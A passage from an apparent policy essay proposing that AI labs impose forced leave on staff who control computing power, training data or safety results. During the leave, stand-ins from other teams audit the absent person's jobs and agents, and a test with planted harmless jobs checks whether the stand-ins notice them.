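A lab would do best to start with the people who control computing power, because forced leave is best suited to misuse of that power and the records already exist. It could then add staff who approve training data or safety results. If the list came to 150 people, ten working days each would total 1,500 days a year, about what six people work in a year. That is a modest cost for a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on AI agents for a typical researcher, although finding six people with the right skills may be harder than paying them.

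Someone outside the research teams would set the leave dates. On the first morning, the lab's systems would close an engineer's accounts, revoke her access keys, stop her agents and hold her scheduled jobs without waiting for her manager. Her work computers would stay in the office. She could keep a general company email account, as sensitive staff in India can, as long as no agent or automated system accepted instructions from it.

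Her stand-in would come from another team if possible. Besides keeping things running, he would account for every job and agent in her name, repeat one of her recent tests from the raw data, and write down each question he could not answer without her. If she were an engineer who runs no tests, he could instead compare a month of her computing use with the projects it was supposed to serve. His notes would go to a security or audit team that reports to the board, and managers in the research division could not edit them first.

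Waivers would need approval from the same team, or from the board for executives. Nobody could receive a waiver two years in a row. Teams will be strongly tempted to exempt the engineers they can least spare, who are likely to have the widest access.

The lab should also check whether the rule works, and it could run a test much as a bank could with false trades. With the consent of a few engineers, the security team could place harmless unexplained jobs in the engineers' accounts before they go on leave and count how many the stand-ins notice. If the stand-ins miss most of them, the lab should improve their instructions before extending the rule to anyone else, or drop the rule.
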